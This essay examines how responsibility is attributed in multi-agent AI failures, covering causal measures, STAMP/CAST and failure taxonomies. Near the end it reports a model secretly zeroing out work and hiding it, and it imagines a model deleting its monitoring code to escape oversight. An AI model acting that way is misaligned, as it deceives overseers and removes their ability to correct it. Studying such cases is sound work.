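### Agents that respond to one another

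Components in a mixed system react to each other, unlike voters in a secret ballot. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to agents that act over several rounds. Each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its next action using a policy, a rule that links its information to its actions.

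They show that the Halpern–Pearl definition can give the wrong result here. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under this definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

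Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore start from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the altered run, and part of the contingency otherwise. In the bodyguard case, changing the assassin's action alone is enough to change the outcome, so the set doesn't include the bodyguard's choice.

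This correction has an awkward result of its own in the refund example. Suppose the second supervisor sees the first one's decision but approves every case regardless. The payment would stop only if both supervisors refused it. If the first refused, the second would see a refusal instead of an approval, so the second approval goes into the contingency. With the corrected definition, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the first supervisor 1/2 and the second 0, even though the second approves every case.

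Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can lower its score by being ready to make more mistakes. An assassin who poisons a drink and has no backup plan has a degree of responsibility of 1. An assassin who would have poisoned the drink at the next opportunity if he had missed the first scores 1/2, because two actions would have to change to prevent the death. The researchers propose a family of measures that doesn't count an agent's own further mistakes, so both assassins score 1.

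To see how much these problems matter in practice, they simulated a card game, Goofspiel, with two teams of two players. Each round reveals a prize card, every player bids a card from their hand, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The researchers treated one team as the agents under investigation and collected 250 games that it lost or drew, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards. They then searched these games exhaustively for causes consisting of up to four actions.

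With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions between them. In at least half of those games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more actions as causes when they should have been contingencies, and the but-for definition counted three or more. After the definitions were corrected, the largest combined change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers converted causes into degrees. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to one of the two corrections, but the other, which removed causes with unnecessary parts, changed its scores in only one of the 250 games.

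Measures of responsibility can rank agents differently even when they use the same list of causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues list 19 ways in which different play would have won a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw. From that list, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the first agent a responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2, while a measure that averages over all 19 ways gives them about 0.32 and 0.61. The first agent could have won the game with a single change, but the second appears in more of the 19 ways.

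### How people divide responsibility with an AI

According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, examined how people judge the responsibility of a person and an AI who share a car.

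Fifty online participants saw simulated commutes on a grid of streets. The human driver knew about road closures, and the AI knew which traffic spots were congested. Neither knew about accidents in advance. At some point the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decided. All 16 commutes failed, meaning the car arrived late for work. Participants rated the human's and the AI's responsibility separately, each from 0 to 100.

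The commutes came in eight pairs. Within a pair, participants saw the same route and the same decisions, but the traffic elsewhere differed, so the opposite decision about who should drive would have succeeded in one commute and failed in the other. If people judge responsibility by what would have happened otherwise, they should rate the human as more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded. On average they did, by 6.48 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so an effect of zero is still plausible.

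Participants also rated the human as more responsible when the decision was bad given the information available at the time, but this made no difference to the AI's average rating. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared these ratings with a model based on how likely the human was to choose differently and whether that would have led to success. The model's predictions correlated well with the average ratings of the human (r = 0.83). For the AI, the time it spent driving gave a closer match (r = 0.96), although its ratings varied little between commutes.

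This somewhat supports the view as a description of how people judge humans, and less so as a description of how they judge AI. The view also fits average ratings better than individual participants' ratings. Time in control best predicted ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants, while the researchers' full model did so for only three.

### Choosing the model and what counts as normal

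The investigator has to choose the model's variables, and that choice can change the degree of responsibility. Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2 in the simple model. In the more detailed model, it is 1 if the investigator allows a contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, and 1/2 otherwise. Baier and colleagues object to giving Billy no responsibility. They argue that if two assassins shoot at the same moment, morality and the law would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

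Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal or typical, since this affects what people call a cause. The refinement can exclude far-fetched contingencies, but someone must decide what is normal. If supervisors normally approve cases without working out the amount, a refusal would be unusual, and the approval might not count as a cause. The approval does count if the normal standard is the careful check in the company's manual. A dispute over which standard applies is about what the supervisor should have done rather than about causation.

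Another difficulty arises when components behave partly at random, as language-model agents often do. Suppose a decision agent misreads an amount in 60% of runs when the unit is missing and in 40% when it is present. If the agent misread an amount in a run where the unit was missing, the probability that it would still have misread it with the unit present could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds, given only those rates. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that different causal models can fit the same behaviour and imply different counterfactuals, and they choose one class of models to get an answer.

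Defenders can reply that any account of a failure makes assumptions like these, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Two investigators who disagree about the refund can see whether they differ over the approval rule or over how the second supervisor would have reacted, and can recalculate with each other's assumptions. In all four rows of the table, the intake and decision agents score at least as high as any supervisor. A ranking that holds under different assumptions deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single equation.

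### The cost of the calculation

Chockler and Halpern prove that computing a degree of responsibility belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as cases grow. The Shapley value also becomes hard to compute in large systems. Baier and colleagues can check one group of components quickly, but the number of possible groups rises from 16 with four components to more than a billion with 30.

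In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) approximate degrees of responsibility. Their program searches for causes using a fixed amount of computing and concentrates on the most promising changes. In tests on three card games, it almost always came closer to the exact degrees than random or brute-force search did. But it requires the chance events behind a run to be known or inferable. Triantafyllou and Radanovic report that when the record contains too little information about these events, a good estimate may be impossible even with unlimited computing. Anyone with only a sparse trace for finding the faulty step would have the same problem when estimating responsibility.

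### From a causal share to blame

A causal share leaves out much of what people usually consider before they blame someone. The refund supervisor's degree of responsibility is 1 whether the job allows 72 seconds or an hour for each case. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and they accept that moral questions require both. Their degree of blame takes into account what the agent knew, but a checking agent that carelessly passed a bad payment could still have the same score as one that passed it on purpose. Dastani and Yazdanpanah would add the agent's motives and the norms that applied to it.

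Legal liability doesn't always match these shares either. If two rocks hit a $100 bottle together and either alone would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern note that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one thrower if the other has no money. Juries sometimes divide a loss by percentages, but they base those percentages on fault rather than shares of causation.

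Supporters of the view can accept all this, because they offer the share as one input to a judgment about blame. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" for this reason. But they also calculate a second kind of share, which counts only what a group could have ensured given what its members knew. In their version of the firing squad, the marksman with the live bullet has the whole causal share, but each of the ten marksmen has 1/10 of the second share, because only all ten together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner.

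## The view that roles and interactions explain failures

A causal share measures how much each component contributed to a failure, but it doesn't explain why several components failed together. Suppose the decision agent, the checking agent and the supervisor in the refund example would each miss one wrong amount in ten. If their misses were independent, only one wrong amount in 1,000 would get past all three. But the checking agent reads the same record as the decision agent, so a record that misleads one will usually mislead the other, and the figure is closer to one in 100. If the supervisor also only has time to see that the checking agent passed the case, the figure is closer to one in ten, which is about what the company would get from one of the three safeguards alone.

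People who explain failures by roles and interactions argue that components can each do what their role asks and still fail together. Here, the checking agent's task was to compare the decision with the record, and it did that correctly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper about where autonomous AI systems need human judgment, argues that interactions can produce failures "that no single component shows", so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Yet Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that organisations are automating individual parts of their workflows in isolation. They give the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent, which may create risks for the bank's other processes.

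A second argument is that a structural explanation still applies when the people or agents in the roles change. If the company replaces its intake agent but the record still has no place for a unit, the decision role will still receive "5000" without one. An explanation based on the old agent's weaknesses would be out of date.

However, the explanation holds only for replacements that treat the bare number the same way, which a clerk who telephones the customer does not. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* takes a similarly moderate position, that the environment, the structure and the agents' characteristics together determine how well an organisation performs.

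### Functional analysis and organisation-centred design

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the best-known account of this kind of explanation in his 1975 paper "Functional Analysis". To explain what a system can do, an analyst breaks that capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts and shows how the parts are organised to produce it. For example, an assembly line can make a complicated product because each worker can do one simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. The workers don't need to know what the product is for. A part's function is what it contributes to the capacity that the analyst wants to explain.

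The same method can explain a failure. The refund company's capacity to pay the right amount depends on the decision role's capacity to read an amount, the checking role's capacity to spot a mismatch, and an arrangement that lets the checking role compare the decision with something other than the record it was based on. Both roles have their capacities, but the arrangement is missing.

Designers of multi-agent systems developed a similar idea for practical reasons. As Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) summarise in *RV4JaCa*, agent-centred design describes a system by its agents' mental states, whereas organisation-centred design describes it by capacities, constraints, roles, groups and rules of interaction. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* adds that a structure defined in terms of roles stays stable as individual agents join or leave.

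That paper's main example is the Dutch gas market. Under the old system, a state monopolist directed a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. Liberalisation removed the monopolist's role, and the hierarchy collapsed. The remaining parties then needed extra capabilities to coordinate without central direction. If gas had stopped flowing, an investigator who examined only the shipper might have found it as competent as before.

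Engelmann and colleagues also built a system that checks interactions without modelling what the participants intend. The system helps a hospital allocate beds. A human user asks an assistant agent to validate a plan, and the assistant exchanges messages with other specialised agents to get the result. A monitor compares the messages with a fixed protocol. If the user changes the subject before the validation is finished, whatever the reason, the monitor reports a violation, and the agents can try to recover.

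### Leveson's accident model

Safety engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and industrial plants long before AI agents existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she explained that she wanted it to go beyond blame and help engineers learn about social and organisational factors as well as technical ones. Older methods concentrated on components that break. *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard-analysis method based on STAMP, also covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed".

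STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, directs a process through control actions. The refund supervisor, for example, controls payments by approving or refusing them. A controller chooses its actions using its understanding of the process, called a process model, which it updates from feedback. Controllers may also direct other controllers. Management sets the supervisor's quota and needs feedback about whether the quota leaves enough time. A system's control structure consists of who directs whom and what feedback they receive.

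An accident happens, according to the model, when the control structure fails to keep the process within safe limits. The investigator therefore looks for control actions that were unsafe in the circumstances. There are four kinds:

1. **A controller does not give a control action that safety requires.** The checking agent doesn't hold back the $5,000 payment.
2. **A controller gives a control action that creates a hazard.** The decision agent approves $5,000.
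3. **A controller gives the right control action too early, too late or in the wrong order.** A supervisor refuses a payment after the payment agent has sent it.
4. **A controller stops a continuing control action too soon or applies it for too long.** A company freezes a suspicious account but lifts the freeze before anyone has looked into it.

The investigator then asks why the action seemed reasonable to the controller at the time. Often the controller's picture of the process was wrong because feedback was missing, late or ambiguous. The decision agent's picture contained a claim for $5,000, but the customer had asked for $50.

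STAMP doesn't avoid intentional language altogether, because a controller's picture of the process is rather like a belief. However, an investigator can explain much of a failure from observable facts, namely what information reached the controller and which action followed. STAMP doesn't require a view on whether the decision agent really believed anything.

### A CAST investigation of the refund

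CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for investigating an accident with this model. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, its purpose is to move attention from "who" to "why" and to find the weaknesses in the control structure that allowed the loss. The course gives one example of a Comair flight that crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after the pilots took off from the wrong runway. An investigator using CAST would identify the pilots' mistake and also ask why their choice made sense to them.

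For the refund, an investigation might proceed as follows. Some details go beyond the original story.

1. **Define the loss and the system.** The company paid $4,950 too much. The hazard is that it approves an amount different from the one the customer is owed. The investigator lists the five events without yet calling any of them the cause.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Management sets the quota and the format of the record. The decision agent, the checking agent and the supervisor can each stop a payment, and all three learn about the claim through the same record. Suppose management receives only a daily count of closed cases.
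3. **Examine each component.** The MIT notes list four things to establish: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context that explains them, and the flaws in its picture of the process. The table below gives these for the refund.
4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** After intake, the customer's own words reach nobody. The system has three controllers with one source of information, and management never learns how little time the supervisor has.
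5. **Recommend changes.** These should make the structure safer whoever fills the roles.

| Component | Responsibility | Unsafe control action | Context | Flaw in its picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision agent | Approve only what the customer is owed | Approved $5,000 | The record had no field for a unit | The figure was in dollars |
| Checking agent | Stop wrong decisions | Did not hold the case back | It had no information except the record | A decision that matched the record was correct |
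| Supervisor | Stop wrong payments | Approved the payment | 72 seconds for each of 400 cases | A case that passed the check was safe |
| Management | Give each role the means to do its task | Set a quota that was too high | It saw only the number of closed cases | Three safeguards were protecting payments |

The intake agent isn't in the table because it didn't direct anything. Its record was ambiguous feedback about the claim. CAST therefore attributes the missing unit to a channel between components, whereas the search for the earliest decisive error attributed it to the intake agent.

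The simplest fix is to require a unit. *Maat* (2026) describes software that applies fixed rules to what agents hand to one another, including whether all the required fields are present. Such a rule would reject "5000" without a currency. The paper matches these checks to known types of failure, but it presents the match as conceptual coverage and doesn't claim that the checks solve them all. If the intake agent wrote "$500" for a claim of $50, for example, the record would have every required field, and the checking agent would still pass the wrong amount. Sending the customer's original message to the checking agent would help with both errors.

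The supervisor's limited time is harder to fix, though the company could divide it differently without hiring anyone. If 20 of the 400 daily cases are for more than $1,000, the supervisor could spend ten minutes on each of them and still have about 44 seconds for each of the others. Someone looking for a single faulty step would probably not have thought of this.

### Failures in teams of language-model agents

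The refund example is invented and suits the view well. The largest study of real failures of this sort is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined why teams of agents often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. Expert annotators closely analysed 150 traces to develop a list of failure modes called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The annotators' agreement on the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. A language model then applied the categories to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

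| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes, with the share of each |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing conversation history (2.8%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Resetting the conversation (2.2%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), drifting from the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
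| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early (6.2%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

The refund would fit at least two of these modes. The decision agent failed to ask for clarification, and verification was incomplete.

The names of the groups make the case for a structural explanation look stronger than it is. An agent ignoring its instructions is a "system design issue" in MAST, but the cause could equally be a weak model. "Inter-agent misalignment" includes an agent acting against its own reasoning. That failure, like disobeying the task, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, can happen to an agent working alone, and together these four make up 53.1% of the failures. The high agreement between annotators means that they could apply the labels consistently, but it isn't evidence that the structure caused the failures.

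Cemri and colleagues have better evidence from experiments in which they changed the organisation but kept the same language model. One of the frameworks they changed was ChatDev, the simulated software company, which originally succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Success rose to 34.4% when they rewrote the roles so that, for example, only the more senior agent could end a discussion. They then changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the reviewers' points had been dealt with, or until a fixed number of rounds had passed. That version succeeded on 40.6% of the tasks.

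These percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 of 32 tasks. Five extra successes could plausibly be luck, and 19 tasks still failed after both changes. A similar experiment with another framework, AG2, gave weaker results. Dividing its work among more specialised roles produced no significant improvement when the agents used GPT-4. The models in the study are also old. A newer model would probably repeat fewer steps whatever the system's structure, but it wouldn't necessarily help a checking agent that has no independent information.

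Later work suggests that an organisation's structure affects which failures can happen. In the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, agents share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private context, as they might if they belonged to different people or firms. Three MAST modes (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) require a shared process, so they don't arise there. Other failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as a team never discovering that one of its agents has a useful capability. The same language model could be exposed to different failures in each kind of system.

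### How errors spread in different structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of structure more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave every system the same prompts, tools and computing budget, and varied only the model and how the agents were organised. They ran 260 configurations across six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged up to the level of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

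They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents debate one another. A centralised team has a coordinator that divides the work and checks it. A hybrid team also has a coordinator, but allows some direct contact between the workers.

| Structure | Success rate | Error amplification in the trace | Numerical errors | Missing context |
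|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 20.9–24.1% | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 23.2% | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 26.4% | not reported |

The last two columns are closest to the refund example. Kim and colleagues count unit-conversion mistakes as numerical errors and failures to use information established earlier as missing context. Both kinds of error were less common when a coordinator or other agents checked intermediate work. The hybrid team had the most numerical errors, apparently because rounding errors passed between agents.

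The figure of 17.2 is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. It estimates, from the text in the traces, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. A bound in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains why it couldn't be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose each of n agents independently gets its part wrong with probability p, and one wrong part is enough to spoil the result. The team then fails with probability

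1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

so a team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. With four agents, the ratio could never be more than 4.

For completed tasks, Kim and colleagues estimate the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates from the table gives an even smaller effect, with ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three. Error amplification didn't predict success after the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination (p = 0.658).

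Together, the measures of coordination added little to the prediction. A model using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicted 36.0% of the variation in success on configurations that weren't used to fit it. Adding the measures of coordination, the single-agent success rate and the interactions between them raised this to 37.3%.

Over all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. The effect was much larger within particular kinds of task, but its direction varied. In financial analysis, average success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a centralised team. In a planning game based on Minecraft, it fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with a centralised team and 17.0% with an independent one. The traces suggest that the difference depends on whether the work can be usefully divided.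 A financial question divides into company filings, news and operations, which several agents can research at once. To build a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the blocks. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the third had necessary work to do.

Another study seems to disagree with Kim and colleagues about central coordination. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error in a team as if it were an infection:

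s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) records how far each agent has taken up the error at time t, A is the matrix of who receives messages from whom, and I is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's present state forward. Agents adopt the error from others at rate β and recover from it at rate δ. The error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how strongly the network can amplify the error. In the experiments, errors quickly reached the whole team when messages went through a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised teams.

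The two results are compatible if the effect of a central agent depends on what it does. Kim and colleagues' coordinator compares the workers' reasoning before combining it, so it can stop an error. A hub that accepts an error and passes it on spreads it to everyone. The refund company's record was this kind of hub, since three roles depended on it and nothing tested it. Calling a structure "centralised" therefore explains little until an investigator knows what information the centre has and how it uses it.

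### Choosing a purpose and a boundary

Cummins accepted that a functional explanation depends on which capacity the analyst wants to explain. People say that the heart's function is to pump because they usually want to explain how blood circulates. The heart also makes a noise, and an analyst who wanted to explain the body's sounds would give it a different function.

The refund supervisor's function also depends on what the company wants to explain. The function is to catch errors if the company wants to explain how it can pay correct amounts, and to release payments quickly if it wants to explain how it closes 400 cases a day. The supervisor did the first badly and the second well. Critics can reasonably say that the method assumes what the supervisor was there to do.

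The reply is that others can inspect the choice of capacity, and once it is made, the rest is a matter of fact. CAST asks investigators to name the loss at the start. If they name an overpayment, they can't also choose whether a checking agent with no independent information helps to prevent it. Cummins also gave a test of whether an analysis is worth having. An analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation is complex enough to be some of the explanation. "The company overpaid because its payment process overpaid" fails this test because it gives the part the same capacity as the system.

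That reply doesn't establish what the supervisor ought to have done. Another philosopher, Larry Wright, proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On this account, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. Companies can often apply the account by looking up why they created a role, but the documents may list several reasons or none.

Investigators also choose where the system ends. The supervisor had 72 seconds because of the quota, and the quota may have come from a budget, which came from competition with cheaper firms. Each of these causes is structural, and investigators could keep tracing them back indefinitely. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on the approach, treats drawing the system's boundaries as part of identifying its hazards. A sensible rule is to include whatever somebody involved in the inquiry can change, which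 here would include the quota but not the state of the company's industry.

This rule gives whoever commissions the inquiry a lot of influence. Managers who regard the quota as fixed could accept a careful analysis that ends by recommending better training for the supervisor. Leveson hoped that her model would give a "less subjective" understanding of accidents, and it at least requires investigators to draw the control structure, so a reader can see if management is missing from it. A union or a regulator could then repeat the analysis with a wider boundary. Causal models have the same weakness, because the investigator chooses the variables.

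### Roles that nobody planned

An organisation chart may not describe what the components do. Suppose the supervisor has learned over several months that the checking agent is nearly always right, and now approves everything it passes. The chart still shows the supervisor making the final decision, but in practice the checking agent makes it.

Some agent teams have no stable structure on which to base an explanation. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) studies methods that let a team adapt its own pattern of collaboration. The same method can produce different patterns depending on its training data and chance, so the researchers trained and tested each setting three times. An explanation based on the pattern in one run might not apply to the next.

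Defenders of the view can answer that by structure they mean how the people and agents actually work together, which may differ from the chart. Engelmann and colleagues note that every multi-agent system has some organisation, even if it is implicit and informal. An investigator can work it out from the trace by recording who sent what to whom and whose decision changed the result. To test the supervisor's role, the investigator can count the cases that the checking agent passed but the supervisor refused. If there were none in 20,000, the supervisor's approval wasn't working as a safeguard, even if the chart showed it as one.

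This works better for informal roles that last. If an agent acts as a coordinator for six messages and never again, the investigator can describe the role but can't compare other runs to see how it affects failures. A role reconstructed this way also comes with no duties set in advance, which is one reason a structural explanation doesn't settle who deserves blame.

### Explaining any failure afterwards

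The most serious difficulty is that almost any failure can be made to look structural in hindsight. If the record had clearly shown "$50" and the decision agent had approved $5,000 anyway, an investigator could still say that the structure lacked a check strong enough to catch a careless agent. That would be true, but something similar could be said of every failure in every system, and it would be just as easy to say that a better agent would have avoided the error.

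MAST is open to this criticism where it classifies an agent's disobedience as a system design failure. But its categories can't be stretched to fit every failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failed forecasts by agent teams to MAST. In one, agents criticised one another until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. Both failures fitted a MAST group. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, which didn't fit any single mode cleanly.

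The paper also suggests that a team's most likely failure mode can be predicted from a description of its structure, before the team runs. Prediction would be a much better test than classification, because a prediction can be wrong. But the suggestion is based on three cases that the researchers had already seen, which is enough reason to try prediction but not to conclude that it works.

An intervention is a stronger test still. Somebody changes the structure, leaves the components alone and counts failures over many runs, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone describes the failures. The refund company could randomly assign claims to four versions of its system, using either the present intake agent or a newer one, each with and without a unit field. The numbers here are invented.

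| Overpayments per 10,000 claims | No unit field | Unit field |
|---|---|---|
| Present intake agent | 20 | 2 |
| Newer intake agent | 18 | 2 |

Given these results, the missing field explains most of the overpayments, and the choice of agent explains few. The structural explanation would have failed if the newer agent had reduced overpayments to 2 without the field and the field had made no difference with the present agent, however convincing the explanation sounded in the report on the first $5,000.

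Structural explanations have sometimes failed this kind of test. The extra roles in AG2 brought no significant improvement with GPT-4, and teams did much worse than a single agent in Kim and colleagues' planning game. But "structural" is more than a label that people attach afterwards, because changing the structure while keeping the same models and tools moved success from 34.9% to 63.1% on one benchmark and from 56.8% to 28.2% on another. The ChatDev result is less clear, partly because there were few tasks and partly because the first change gave individual agents new instructions, which a critic could call an improvement to the components.

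An intervention also doesn't show that structure is the only explanation. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better, and that adding agents tended to reduce success once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. If both the field and the newer agent reduced overpayments, both would be part of the explanation, and the company could choose the cheaper repair.

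These tests compare failure rates, so they support claims about a kind of failure more directly than claims about a single run. If adding the unit field cuts overpayments from 20 to 2 per 10,000 claims, the missing field was probably the reason for any given overpayment in the old system. To say more about a particular overpayment, the investigator needs the trace. For the $5,000 payment, it shows that the decision role received "5000" without a unit and returned an amount in dollars.

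## The view that agents' intentions must be part of the explanation

A trace sometimes also contains the agent's own account of why it acted. Suppose the decision agent in the refund example wrote this before it approved the claim: "5000 is far above the usual amount, so the unit may be wrong. Asking would put this case over the 30-second target. Approve." The messages between the roles and the loss are the same as before. But an investigator who reported only that the decision role received a number without a unit would leave out that the agent suspected the problem and approved the claim anyway.

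One argument for including intentions is that agents in the same role can behave differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes on its Alignment Science Blog an experiment in which various models worked in a simulated AI laboratory. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of the work with zeros, let the run look successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it. Because the models had the same role, the role can't explain this difference.

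Someone who prefers structural explanations could accept this and say only that the models have different dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations. But knowing an agent's goal also helps to predict what it will do in a situation its designers did not foresee. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses software agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level behave identically until somebody moves the coin. When researchers moved it, an agent that had practised only on normal levels ignored the coin and ran to the end, while one that had practised with coins in many places went to the coin.

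The right remedy can also depend on intention. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating the motives of AI models, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. The essay argues that a model deliberately escaping oversight would get around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

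Law and ordinary morality also treat deliberate harm differently from accidental harm. A human clerk who misread "5000" might need a clearer form, but a clerk who had written the note above would be expected to explain their actions.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics, and one taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this when they expect a chess program to protect its queen, even if they know nothing about its code. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means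 being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict this way.

Taking the intentional stance toward the decision agent means attributing to it a desire to meet its target and a belief that questions take time. We would then predict that it will skip other slow steps too, including any the company adds later.

Other philosophers require more. As Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Donald Davidson held that a reason for acting must cause the action as well as make sense of it. Manuel Velasquez, writing about corporations, distinguished the intentions of a conscious mind from "as-if" intentions, which people ascribe by analogy. An investigator can leave open whether an agent is conscious, but must determine whether the reason caused the action. The agent's note makes sense of the approval but doesn't show that the speed target caused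 it.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

Ward and colleagues turn the idea of a reason into a formal definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent, provided that *a′* was guaranteed to cause *o* too:

value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* with *o* guaranteed

The full definition covers sets of outcomes and requires that a set contain nothing superfluous. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

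Suppose the decision agent gives 10 points to meeting its target, which it can do by approving the claim, and 2 points to settling a doubt about an amount, which it can do by asking about the unit. If the case were certain to meet the target anyway, asking would be worth 12 points and the agent would have asked instead, so it approved in order to meet the target. If the $5,000 payment were certain anyway, asking would still be worth only 2 points, so the overpayment was a side effect.

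Falling outside this definition of intent doesn't excuse the overpayment. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. The wider notion of indirect intent also includes side effects that are almost certain, so Bob's destruction of the car would count as intentional. The overpayment might still not count, because according to the note, the unit only "may" be wrong, and going ahead despite a known risk is closer to recklessness.

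The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which nobody can look up in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a behavioural test, which they tried with GPT-4, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin, so by this test it had intended the user to get an ambulance.

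Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, this implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger. It is often hard to change one fact without changing what else the agent infers. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches their first definition if the agent always finds the best action and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but that is debatable.

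### A score for functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system as a whole behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators would give it planning problems, tasks with several tools, and interruptions, and then score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** it works towards a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
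- **Volition:** it starts actions that nobody requested.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together.

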